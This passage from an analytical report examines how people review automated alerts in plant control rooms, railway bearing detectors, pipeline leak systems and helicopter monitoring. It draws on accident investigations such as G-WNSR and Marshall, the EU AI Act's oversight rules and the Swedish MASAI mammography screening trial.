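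Reviewers cannot learn from a colour code or a maintenance credit whether their past decisions were right. After the North Sea trials, the CAA's report recommended that manufacturers and overhaul workshops reliably record the condition of every gearbox they open, and that operators have an effective way to ask for the results. This would give reviewers feedback on the parts they reject, but not on the alerts they dismiss.

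## Industrial systems in service

Bristow's engineers could wait for another flight's data or send a gearbox to a workshop. Reviewers in industry often have less time or never see the machine. How much they learn about their mistakes also depends on the industry. A railway can open the bearings it removes, while a pipeline regulator usually learns of a leak only after it happens.

| Setting | Who confirms an alert | Usual time to decide | What the records show |
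|---|---|---|---|
| Process-plant control room | Operator at the console | Seconds to minutes | How many alarms there were, but rarely whether they were right |
| Freight railway | Detector desk and train crew | Minutes | Removed bearings with no defect, and derailments |
| Pipeline | Controller | Minutes | Leaks that someone else found first |
| Factory machines and wind turbines | Vibration analyst, often remote | Days to weeks | Very little outside blind tests |

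### Alarms in the control room

Operators in a refinery or power station answer alarms while running the plant. If an alarm means that a tank is nearly full, the operator may have to close a valve before the tank overflows. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls for operators to have enough time to complete their response before the plant's condition gets worse.

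In the 1990s, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems in chemical plants and power stations. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) reported significant shortcomings at a number of plants and saw value in measurable targets. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) warned that poor alarm systems can lead operators to miss critical events and had contributed to several major accidents. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE's 1998 report concluded that alarm problems like those at one refinery that had suffered an explosion were widespread in industry and preventable.

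Digital control systems make the problem worse because engineers can add alarms easily. OEDigital's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform with more than 10,000 separate alarms and explains that operators facing a flood of alarms may give up on the system and acknowledge them without looking. ABB Review (2007), a control-system supplier's magazine, called more than 2,000 alarms per operator per day, or about one every 43 seconds, typical of many plants.

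The usual targets for alarm rates come from two documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from a UK-based association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 sets the acceptable level at about 150 alarms per operator per day, or roughly one every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage at about 300 per day. OEDigital reports an HSE target of no more than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset.

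These targets rest mainly on plant experience and judgements about how much one person can handle. They aren't estimates of how many faults operators miss at each alarm rate. If each alarm took two minutes to handle, one every ten minutes would take up a fifth of the operator's time, while 2,000 a day would require about 67 hours of work. Ten alarms in ten minutes would require 20 minutes of work, so even a plant that meets the target after an upset relies on the operator to postpone some alarms or handle them faster.

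A plant that cuts its alarms from 2,000 a day to 150 has clearly reduced its operators' workload, but the counts don't show whether operators miss fewer faults. If a tank's level hovers around its upper limit, one sensor might trigger an alarm every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day. Engineers can stop this by requiring the level to fall well below the limit before the alarm resets, which has little effect on detection. They could remove just as many alarms by deleting the ones that seldom lead to action, but one of these might be the only warning of a rare fault.

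ABB Review describes a function that hides alarms under certain conditions, which carries a similar risk. A low-flow alarm is useless when an operator has deliberately stopped the pump. But if the pump fails and the software classifies the failure as a deliberate stop, the operator won't see the alarm. The study of the simulated formaldehyde plant gave some evidence that filtering helps during an alarm flood, but it did not test this kind of mistake.

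Human Factors 101 quotes HSE's 1997 advice that a plant's safety should not ultimately rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. A tank might therefore have a separate switch that stops the pump if the level keeps rising. The plant can also learn about missed faults by counting how often the switch operated after an alarm that nobody acted on.

### Hot bearings beside the track

A failing wheel bearing on a freight train can get hot enough to destroy the axle and derail the train. Tarawneh, Aranda and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into wayside hot-box detector efficacy and optimization*, report that the United States has more than 6,000 trackside detectors, typically 15 to 30 miles apart. Infrared sensors measure each bearing's temperature as it passes. One common rule triggers an alert if the bearing is more than 170°F (94°C) hotter than the surrounding air, or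 more than 95°F (53°C) hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle.

The crew stops the train and inspects the bearing after a high reading. Railways may also have a desk where staff watch for worrying readings below the alert threshold. At Norfolk Southern, the desk's procedures governed how staff used detector readings and passed them to crews, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024).

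Both false alarms and missed failures appear in the industry's records. Tarawneh and colleagues cite a study in which the bearing manufacturer Amsted Rail found no defect in nearly 40% of the bearings that railways removed between 2001 and 2007 after a detector had flagged them. They also report that from 2009 to 2018, detectors in the United States and Canada failed to flag 151 defective bearings, all of which led to derailments.

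These figures don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The 40% covers only bearings that staff removed, not alerts that a crew dismissed after an inspection. The 151 excludes defective bearings that a detector missed but someone found before they failed. A bearing with no visible defect may also have been running hot, in which case the detector measured correctly but the heat was a poor sign of damage.

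Some misses happen because the detector reads too low. A project summary from the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley (UTRGV) reports that detectors tend to underestimate bearing temperatures. Tarawneh and colleagues had earlier found that the error grows as the bearing gets hotter, so it is largest when accuracy matters most. Accuracy also depends on which part of the bearing the sensor scans, and readings from the raceway nearer the middle of the train were the most accurate.

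Other failures are missed because a bearing can fail between detectors. Parts of a failing bearing can reach 800°C in about 25 minutes. At 50 mph, a train takes 18 minutes to cover 15 miles and 36 minutes to cover 30, so the whole failure could happen between detectors 30 miles apart. In one case that Tarawneh and colleagues cite, a bearing failed 96 seconds after passing a detector that gave no alert.

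Acoustic detectors identify damaged bearings by sound rather than heat. MxV Rail (2023), a railway research company, describes a test in which inspectors found a defect serious enough to require replacement in about 97% of the bearings the detector flagged. The figure for heat detectors is about 60%, but Tarawneh and colleagues explain that railways set the acoustic system to flag only severe damage, usually spread over more than 90% of a raceway. Its high predictive value therefore comes partly from a strict threshold that lets many defective bearings pass. The United States and Canada also had fewer than 30 acoustic systems.

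### When a person stops the train before the alert

Comparing a bearing's temperature with those of other bearings can reveal a problem before the temperature reaches the alert threshold. In 2002, Union Pacific began calculating how much each bearing's temperature differed from those of the other bearings on the same train. If a detector reads 30 degrees low for every bearing, the hottest one still stands out. In 1997, Canadian National had begun tracking individual bearings from one detector to the next.

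In 2022, Norfolk Southern staff who analysed trends stopped trains 876 times before any alert, and crews removed a car on 158 of those occasions, according to company counts published by Railway Age. Crews also removed cars 84 times after discovering an overheated bearing. The analysts could find faults that had not triggered an alert, which a reviewer under serial confirmation could not do. But about 82% of their stops did not lead to a removal. Some of these stops may have uncovered other problems, such as a sticking brake, so they were not necessarily all false alarms.

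Dividing the 242 removed cars by 2.2 billion temperature readings shows that about one reading in nine million led to a removal. Railway Age does this calculation but presents the result as the odds of a derailment like the one at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. It can't give those odds, because the railway caught these cars in time.

American railways changed their practices after that derailment. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) lowered the temperature at which crews must stop and inspect a train from 200°F to 170°F, effective 1 July 2023. It also reviewed railways' methods of trend analysis to make common recommendations. Fortune (2024) reports that the six largest railways promised to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart. These steps were voluntary, and Roll Call (2024) notes that the federal government neither required nor regulated the detectors and that thresholds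 varied between railways.

The lower threshold may gain little time when a bearing fails quickly. At the average rate implied by 800°C in 25 minutes, a bearing warms another 30°F in about half a minute, during which a train at 50 mph travels less than half a mile. The change should help more with bearings that warm slowly, but it will also stop more trains with healthy bearings. Some railways already used 170°F and did not have to change.

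Trend analysis can use a longer history of readings, but it needs people and data. FRA (2023) advised railways to review their thresholds, consider analysing trends in real time, and train the people who calibrate detectors. According to Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data*, the agency later urged them to assign enough staff to respond to readings and to share data when a train moves onto another railway's track. Without that data, staff at the second railway could fail to recognise that a warm bearing has been heating up for a hundred miles.

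### Leaks that other people find

Pipeline controllers work in remote control rooms, where they can see pressure and flow readings but not the pipe. Leak-detection software, which the industry calls computational pipeline monitoring, checks these readings for signs of a leak. The simplest method compares the volume entering a section with the volume leaving it. More elaborate systems simulate the flow and compare the simulation with the readings.

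A small leak can stay below the threshold for a long time. Suppose a line carries 10,000 barrels an hour and the software raises an alert only when the difference reaches 1%. A leak of 50 barrels an hour would go unflagged while it spilled 1,200 barrels a day. Starting a pump or opening a valve also changes the flow, so a sensitive threshold causes false alarms. Raising the threshold during such changes avoids the false alarms but also hides leaks that begin then.

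A study for the federal pipeline regulator looked at who had identified releases. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* summarised the results before publication.

| Type of pipeline | Releases that the control room identified |
|---|---|
| Hazardous liquids | 17% |
| Gas transmission | 16% |
| Gas distribution to homes and businesses | Less than 1% |

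Members of the public were more likely to identify a spill than the companies' own detection systems, which suggests that pipeline operators rely heavily on people outside the control room. The 17% figure is not the software's hit rate, however, because most of the operators' events cited in the final study, Kiefner and Associates' *Leak Detection Study* (2012), occurred on lines with no such software or only a very basic version, according to Atmos International (2014), which sells leak-detection systems. The percentages also describe older technology, since the events date from January 2010 to July 2012.

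Atmos International has a commercial reason to blame missing or inferior equipment, but it concedes that many of the more sophisticated systems failed to detect leaks. It also reports that the study repeatedly attributed failures to false alarms and to a loss of sensitivity when flow was changing. In comments on the draft, two pipeline industry associations objected that nobody had examined whether leak detection would have reduced the harm in each case (API/AOPL, 2012). For example, an alert that comes after an hour adds nothing if a passer-by saw the oil within minutes.

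Controllers can also miss a failure that the system has flagged. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2006) examined the systems that show pipeline data to controllers, including the systems' role in leak detection. Pressure can fall because of a leak or a normal change in operation, so a controller may attribute a real alert to normal operation, as happened at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Past false alarms make the harmless explanation more believable.

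Accident data cover only actual releases, so they contain no false alarms. To calculate the predictive value of leak alerts, an operator would need to record every alert, including those that controllers dismissed, and later check the line for a leak. American federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require hazardous-liquid pipeline operators to have an effective leak detection system and to evaluate it. The factors operators must consider, at a minimum, include the speed of detection and the line's leak history, but not the hit rate or false-alarm rate.

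### Analysts at a distance

In factories, a vibration analyst often decides whether an alert becomes a work order. Löwenmark and colleagues report that analysts in Swedish plants usually also set the alert rules for each monitored component, because they can't examine every recording. When a reading triggers an alert, an analyst reviews the signal and, if the fault has developed far enough, writes a note and requests maintenance.

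Löwenmark and colleagues describe these systems as having a high hit rate but many false alarms. As with helicopters, the hit rate is less certain than the false alarm rate, because a fault that breaks no rule never reaches the analyst.

Some companies now sell remote analysis as a service. Machinery Lubrication's *AI + Human Expertise*, which promotes the supplier AssetWatch, claims that the company's engineers filter out false positives and highlight the alerts that matter. It says one customer prevented 15 equipment failures in six months. It gives no count of the false alerts the engineers removed or the real ones they dismissed. As with any part replaced early, nobody can be sure the 15 failures would have happened.

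### Sixteen teams and one damaged gearbox

A blind test can measure both false alarms and missed failures, because the organisers can take the machine apart afterwards. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran one using a 750-kilowatt wind-turbine gearbox that had lost its oil twice in the field. Sheng (2012) reports the results in *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study*.

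NREL ran the damaged gearbox on a test stand with 12 vibration sensors, at two speeds and up to half its rated power. It gave the data to seven universities and nine private organisations, which had two months to diagnose the faults without knowing what was damaged. A workshop then opened the gearbox and listed 12 kinds of damage. The teams agreed that vibration analysis should have been able to detect seven of them.

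No team found more than five of the seven faults, and most missed more faults than they falsely reported. *A Two-Stage Diagnosis Framework for Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring* (Tamilselvan, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes how one team found five without a false alarm. The team's software first picked out suspicious frequencies, and a second stage then checked them on charts. Another team, from Impact Technologies, found three faults and wrongly reported a damaged planet gear.

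The best score overstates what an operator could expect from a typical analyst. If all 16 teams had a 50% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, there would be a 98% chance that at least one team would find five or more. The test also had no healthy gearbox, so it could not measure how often teams would report damage in a healthy machine. It could only show whether they named the wrong component in a damaged one.

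The count of seven is also open to question. Tamilselvan and colleagues note that the damage listed for one set of bearings was on a spacer, and that another bearing was corroded only on surfaces that the rollers did not touch. General Electric's team thought such corrosion could not be detected from vibration. The best teams would look better if these two items were left out, and worse if all 12 were counted.

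Even a correct diagnosis could be partly accidental. General Electric's team suspected damage to the inner ring of a bearing on the high-speed shaft, and the workshop found that the bearing had overheated. The team doubted that the overheating had caused the vibration pattern, and suggested small scratches or dents instead. It had also seen signs of cage damage, which the workshop did not report.

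Impact Technologies missed one fault because its analysts made a reasonable comparison with older data. They saw a clear sign of damage to a bearing on the intermediate shaft, but the same sign appeared in data from when NREL considered the gearbox healthy, so they decided the evidence was too weak to report a fault. The workshop later found several kinds of damage in that bearing.

Analysts monitoring machines in service usually have a longer history of each machine than these teams had, which should make faults easier to find. But they also have far more machines to watch and less than two months for each. NREL's *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Vibration Analysis Benchmarking Datasets* reports very few attempts to validate commercial wind-turbine monitoring systems, so buyers have little other evidence for judging these systems.

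### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

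These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts that already need safety approval.

Many of the systems in this section may fall outside Article 14. A fixed limit of 170°F that engineers set is not AI under the Act. The Act's list of infrastructure includes gas supply but not oil pipelines. Aircraft and trains come under separate safety laws, and Article 14 affects them only when the EU takes it into account in new rules under those laws.

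Where Article 14 applies, it sets no limit on missed faults or false alarms after human review. It requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, but has no such rule for infrastructure. Article 15 requires suppliers to state the AI system's accuracy in its instructions. A water company could therefore know its leak detector's hit rate and have a trained operator with the power to override it, without measuring how many real leaks that operator dismisses.

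## Accidents in which the division of work failed

After a serious accident, investigators can examine the broken part, the stored readings and the decisions people made about them, so they can often find the step at which the warning failed. Routine maintenance records rarely show this. The four accidents below are ordered by how far the warning got, from a cracked gear that triggered no alert to a railway bearing whose alarm reached the crew too late.

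### A crack that shed too little metal

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off an EC225 helicopter, LN-OJF, as it returned to Bergen from an oil platform. All 13 people on board died. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), the cause was a fatigue fracture in one of the eight second-stage planet gears in the main gearbox. The crack began at a tiny pit in the gear's surface and spread underneath.

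The gearbox had a chip detector, which warns of metal particles in the oil, but it gave no warning, and the damage barely became detectable before the gear broke. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the crack had released only a limited quantity of particles as it grew, and that nobody had anticipated this kind of failure. The investigators had already judged, in a preliminary report quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash*, that the existing mandatory and supplementary warning systems were unlikely to detect such a fracture.

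Neither a better reviewer nor automatic action could have helped, because there was no alert. A lower threshold helps only if a cracked gear produces noticeably more metal than a sound one. If the d′ between them were 0.5, a threshold low enough to catch half the cracked gears would also flag 31% of the sound ones, and an operator could not ground that many healthy aircraft.

The remedy therefore had to be better evidence. EASA's certification rules did not specify how well a chip detector must perform, and Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended that they do so.

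Gears already removed from service could also have provided evidence. According to the trade magazine Vertical's summary of the investigation, one supplier's second-stage planet gears had a limit of 4,400 flight hours in the EC225, but inspectors scrapped all of them before they reached it. Only about 10% of the other supplier's gears reached it. Yet Airbus Helicopters did not cut open and inspect any of these gears between the 2009 accident to a related helicopter, G-REDL, and the loss of LN-OJF. Doing so might have revealed cracks under the surface, and it would have caused no false alarms because the gears were already scrap.

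### A reading ten times over the limit

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, G-WNSR, lost tail-rotor control about four feet above a North Sea platform. It spun half a turn and stopped near the edge of the deck. None of the 11 people on board was hurt. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in its *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), traced the failure to a bearing on the shaft that adjusts the angle of the tail-rotor blades.

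The monitoring system had detected the problem the day before the accident. One condition indicator compared high-frequency vibration in the tail-rotor gearbox with the helicopter's own baseline, and its alert threshold was 1.75 times that baseline. The indicator first exceeded the threshold about four flying hours before the accident, and by the end of that day's flying it had reached just over 17.

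A licensed engineer in Aberdeen downloaded the data that evening. The main software showed every component as green, because this indicator was in a separate set of tools whose charts engineers had to inspect one by one. The company's written procedure omitted this chart, so an engineer who followed the procedure exactly might never have opened the chart. This engineer did, and he noticed that the red threshold line was unusually low. The software had stretched the vertical scale to fit the high readings, which squeezed the line towards the bottom.

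The engineer asked a colleague to look at the chart. They suspected that a reading was over the limit and tried to enlarge the chart, but the zoom did not work. In the main software, users could zoom in by dragging the mouse down and right or up and right. In the separate tools, only dragging down and right zoomed in, and any other direction zoomed out. Neither the user guide nor the training mentioned this difference. The engineers began to think that the chart's odd scale might be a software fault.

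The colleague went back to his own work. The first engineer, who had been called home earlier in the shift about an attempted break-in, meant to tell his supervisor but forgot, and he released the helicopter at about 11.45 p.m. A support team in Norway reviewed the same data the next morning and recognised the problem, but did not contact Aberdeen until 1.11 p.m., more than four hours after the accident.

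The pilots also had a chance to stop. On the accident flight's first leg, nine of 12 readings were over the threshold, but the system did not show them in the cockpit. When the helicopter then lifted off from another platform, it swung 45° to the right despite full left pedal. The commander landed, tried again and found that the controls responded normally, so the pilots blamed the wind and continued. The AAIB calls this plan continuation bias, an unconscious tendency to continue with the original plan when conditions have changed.

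### What would have saved the bearing check

Lowering the threshold would not have helped. The manufacturer tried other thresholds on G-WNSR's stored data, and none gave more than the original four flying hours of warning. New algorithms and other indicators extended the warning to just over 16 hours, but the developers already knew which bearing had failed.

A better display probably would have helped. The AAIB concluded that staff would have replaced the bearing before the next flight if they had identified the high readings. The manufacturer already had newer software whose opening page listed every reading over its limit. The operator had been testing it since 2015 but could not switch until the manufacturer revised the maintenance manual, which it did in March 2017. Users of the new software had a higher threshold of 2.5, set after a run of false alerts, but a reading of 17 would have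 exceeded either limit.

After the accident, the manufacturer restored the threshold to 1.75 for everyone, and operators inspected this bearing across the fleet. The inspections were a rare chance to check bearings that had not triggered an alert. By April 2017, operators of 253 helicopters had reported back and had removed 19 shafts.

| Indicator | Helicopters | Shafts removed | Bearings with unusual wear |
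|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.75 | 10 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Not given as a reason for removal | 243 | 9 | 0 or 1 |

Only one of the 19 bearings had unusual wear, and the AAIB does not identify which group it came from. At most one of the ten vibration alerts therefore correctly indicated a worn bearing, and about 4% of helicopters with sound bearings triggered an alert. The split between the groups is slightly uncertain, because the AAIB also writes that most of the shafts came back for slight stiffness that mechanics felt by hand. Bearings that passed the inspection stayed in service, so they may have had hidden damage.

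Preventing a crash is well worth ten extra removals across a fleet. Ten crews receiving the same alert over the sea would be more serious, because an emergency landing has its own risks. A higher threshold for cockpit warnings might avoid most of these false alarms, depending on how far above 1.75 the ten readings were.

After two earlier EC225 accidents, investigators found that an indicator could have revealed a failing gearbox shaft 4.62 and 4.75 flying hours beforehand, but the operator had been reviewing the data every ten hours. The manufacturer later added a cockpit warning for that indicator, which set a precedent for alerting the crew directly instead of waiting for a download.

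With a warning time of about four hours, the interval between downloads matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If failures happen at random times, downloads every 25 hours, the longest interval the CAA allows, would fall within those four hours only 16% of the time. Downloading every five hours, the limit set by G-WNSR's operator, raises the chance to 80%. The AAIB made two recommendations on getting vibration data to the right people sooner, and it was still updating the file on the accident's recommendations in January 2026.

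The operator also began requiring a second licensed engineer to check the data before each release, although two engineers had already looked at G-WNSR's chart and neither could read it.

### Seventeen hours of alarms

In Marshall, Michigan, people received the alarms and repeatedly explained them away. According to the NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), a 30-inch Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured at 5.58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, near the end of a planned shutdown. The company did not discover the rupture for more than 17 hours, during which it restarted the line twice.

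The control room was in Edmonton, Canada. Each shift had 22 operators, two shift leads and one analyst for the software that compared the oil entering and leaving each section of the pipeline. Alarms began within minutes of the rupture and recurred over three shifts. The staff attributed them to column separation, in which low pressure lets a pocket of vapour form and break the column of oil. This distorts the volume calculation and can set off a leak alarm when there is no leak.

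Column separation was a familiar explanation for the alarms. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports three column separations on the same line in the previous 12 months. At that rate, if a rupture happens once in 30 years and both cause the same alarms, the odds favour column separation by 90 to 1, so it was a reasonable first guess.

The mistake was to act on the guess without evidence that could distinguish a vapour pocket from a leak. Pumping more oil should close a vapour pocket, but it also feeds a leak. Michigan Public (2012) gives 4 a.m. and 7.10 a.m. as the times of the restarts, so the company had about ten hours before the first restart to send someone to look at the line. The National Energy Board, Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, found that controllers were still trying to resolve the supposed column separation when an outside caller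 reported the rupture at 11.17 a.m., and that staff had not followed approved procedures.

A more sensitive leak detector would have changed little, because the existing one had already triggered repeated alarms. A better-trained controller might have recognised the rupture, but would still have had mostly the same remote readings. An automatic block on restarting would have been more dependable, as long as it could be lifted only after a physical inspection.

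The two restarts accounted for 81% of the estimated 843,444 gallons released, or about 683,000 gallons. The block would have prevented that part of the spill, but about 160,000 gallons would still have escaped. It would also have delayed operations after every column separation. With three separations a year and one rupture in 30 years, there would be 90 unnecessary delays for each rupture. The block would be worthwhile if one delay did less harm than a spill of about 7,600 gallons.

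Applying the same rule to every leak alarm would be much more expensive. In the Inside Climate News article, a pipeline safety consultant estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. If this informal estimate is roughly right, a controller who dismissed every alarm would be correct about 99% of the time but would miss every leak the system detected.

The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations in response, six of them to Enbridge, according to an NTSB letter. Most of the others went to regulators and industry bodies.

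### A hot bearing between two detectors

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. The train had passed three trackside detectors. The NTSB published their readings in its preliminary report that month.

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing's temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F |
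| Salem | about 11 miles | 103°F |
| East Palestine | about 19 miles | 253°F |

Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170°F to 200°F hotter than the surrounding air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference was above 200°F. The reading at Salem was well below both levels, so it produced only a low-priority alert for staff at a remote desk. The crew received no warning until the East Palestine detector sent an alarm with an instruction to stop, and the bearing failed while they were slowing the train.

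One analyst, working from home, was monitoring alerts from every detector on the railway that night. PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* reports that he did not see the Salem alert. NTSB investigators learnt that he had no formal meal or toilet breaks and ran to get his lunch. But the railway's rules required no action after a single raised reading, so an analyst who saw the alert and followed the rules would still have let the train continue. Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty and was aiming for three. More staff are more likely to notice an alert, but they can stop a train like this one only if the rules let them act on it.

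The industry's later decision to stop trains at 170°F would not have caught the bearing at Salem. That would have required a threshold of about 100°F, which could have stopped far more trains. Norfolk Southern's detectors took about six million readings a day in 2022. If one reading in 100,000 were above 100°F, the railway would have to stop about 60 trains a day, more than 20 times the rate at which its analysts stopped trains before any alert that year.

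A rule based on the rise between detectors might have been more selective. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in 11 miles, which is harder to explain by hot weather or a detector that always reads high. But a sticking brake could cause a similar rise, so some of the extra stops would still be for sound bearings.

Detectors spaced closer together would have gained some time. If the temperature had risen steadily after Salem, a detector 15 miles further on would have read about 220°F above air temperature. If the rise had kept accelerating in proportion to the temperature, the reading would have been about 208°F. Either reading would have triggered the most serious alarm about four miles earlier, or roughly five minutes at the train's speed. That might have been enough time to stop the train before the bearing failed, but these detectors tend to underestimate the heat of a failing bearing.

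Stopping the train automatically at East Palestine would have saved only the few seconds the crew took to react. To be useful, a decision had to come about 20 minutes earlier, when the evidence was much weaker.

### A fault found by looking

People also find faults before an accident happens, although these cases attract less attention. On 13 June 2022, a post-flight maintenance check at Norwich Airport found wear on a cover at the tail rotor of a Leonardo AW139 helicopter, G-CIMU, and the bearing behind the cover had failed. AAIB investigators concluded that the helicopter would probably have lost tail-rotor control if it had kept flying. The failure of a similar bearing caused a fatal AW169 accident in 2018.

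The mechanics found the damage on the part itself. A reviewer who sees only what the software flags would not have had that evidence, so the case is a good reason to keep some physical inspections even where monitoring is in place. If the vibration readings had stayed below their thresholds, the mechanics would also have caught something the machine missed, but the discovery alone does not establish that.

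Documented cases of people rightly overruling an alert are harder to find. If an engineer correctly blames an alert on a loose cable, the helicopter flies safely and nobody writes an accident report. Even the G-CIMU near miss reached investigators only because the part had visibly failed.

### The alerts that led to nothing

Accident reports can't show how often people fail, because investigators start from failures. Suppose reviewers at one company wrongly dismiss 5 of 1,000 real alerts, and reviewers at another wrongly dismiss 5 of 10. If each mistake causes an accident, both companies will have five reports of such accidents. Someone who read only those reports could not tell which company's reviewers were more accurate.

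The missing figures are mostly about routine operations. To judge whether Enbridge's controllers dismissed alarms too readily, we would need a record of every leak alarm from the previous year and what each turned out to be. For Norfolk Southern, we would need to know how many other bearings read about 103°F that week and reached their destinations safely. The fleet inspection after G-WNSR is unusual because it supplied some of these figures. It showed that an alert from that indicator usually did not mean a worn bearing, which makes the engineers' doubts about a strange chart easier to understand.

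Knowing the outcome also makes the evidence look clearer than it did at the time. A reader of the G-WNSR report can go straight to the one chart that mattered, while the engineer came across it among many others during a busy shift. The manufacturer later found that pilots very rarely use full pedal in flight, and that it had happened in each previous failure of this bearing. That finding makes the swing on the first platform look like an obvious warning, but the pilots did not have that information when they blamed the wind.

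Recommendations can be one-sided for a related reason. Accident Investigation Board Norway states that its reports are meant to improve flight safety, and the AAIB also investigates to prevent accidents. Their investigators have good reason to propose any measure that would have prevented the accident they are studying, but they don't have to estimate how many sound aircraft it would ground. If the Aberdeen engineers had grounded a healthy helicopter because of a software fault, the cost would have appeared in the operator's accounts and probably nowhere else.

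A single case can still prove that a weakness exists. Before the G-WNSR accident, nobody had documented that dragging a mouse the wrong way could keep engineers from reading a value ten times over its limit. To learn how common such weaknesses are, an operator could pick ordinary alerts at random, including dismissed ones, and investigate them as thoroughly as an accident by opening the part, recovering what the reviewer saw on the screen, and asking why they decided as they did.

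## Randomised trials in breast screening

Investigating dismissed alerts shows what one workflow misses. An operator could test whether a different workflow would do better by assigning cases to the two at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. The evidence from aircraft, railways and pipelines in service comes from operating records, trials on a single fleet and accident investigations, none of which assigned cases this way. Randomised trials in breast screening have done so with more than 100,000 women.

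A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Cancer is rare among the women screened, as faults are in a fleet. Screening finds it in about five or six women in 1,000. But doctors eventually learn of many of the cancers they missed, because the women develop symptoms and a cancer registry records the diagnosis.

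### From marks on an X-ray to a risk score

Older software, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on the image and left the decision to the radiologist. Large studies published in 2007 and 2015 found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they also had to consider whether one radiologist with the software could match two without it. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on this question in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*.

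Newer software is trained on large collections of images and can give a whole examination a risk score. A screening programme can use the score to decide how many people should look at each mammogram.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested software-assisted reading of mammograms at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without the software. In the other group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score.

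This resembles two-threshold routing, except that a person still looked at every image. The radiologists could see the score as they read, and Hernström and colleagues wanted it to influence them so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Under the contingent-criterion model, readers should make the same kind of adjustment. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves.

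*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of two years' follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The counts of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Software and one or two readers | Two readers |
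|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, the increase in cancers found was 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learnt to use the software better as the trial went on, although chance could also explain the difference.

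### What counts as a missed cancer

The trial mainly tested whether the new workflow would miss more cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new workflow therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces misses.

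The higher hit rate (80.5% versus 73.8%, a statistically significant difference) is consistent with this, because finding more cancers at screening raises the hit rate even if just as many interval cancers appear later. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With 338 cancers found and 93 interval cancers, it would still have been 78%.

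Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the control group's radiologists would find at the next screening or later. Finding these early may help the women, since most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some may never have caused harm and so did not need treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. However, among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

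In the same way, a detector that leads staff to replace lightly pitted bearings early may show a higher hit rate without preventing any failures.

### A larger study without random assignment

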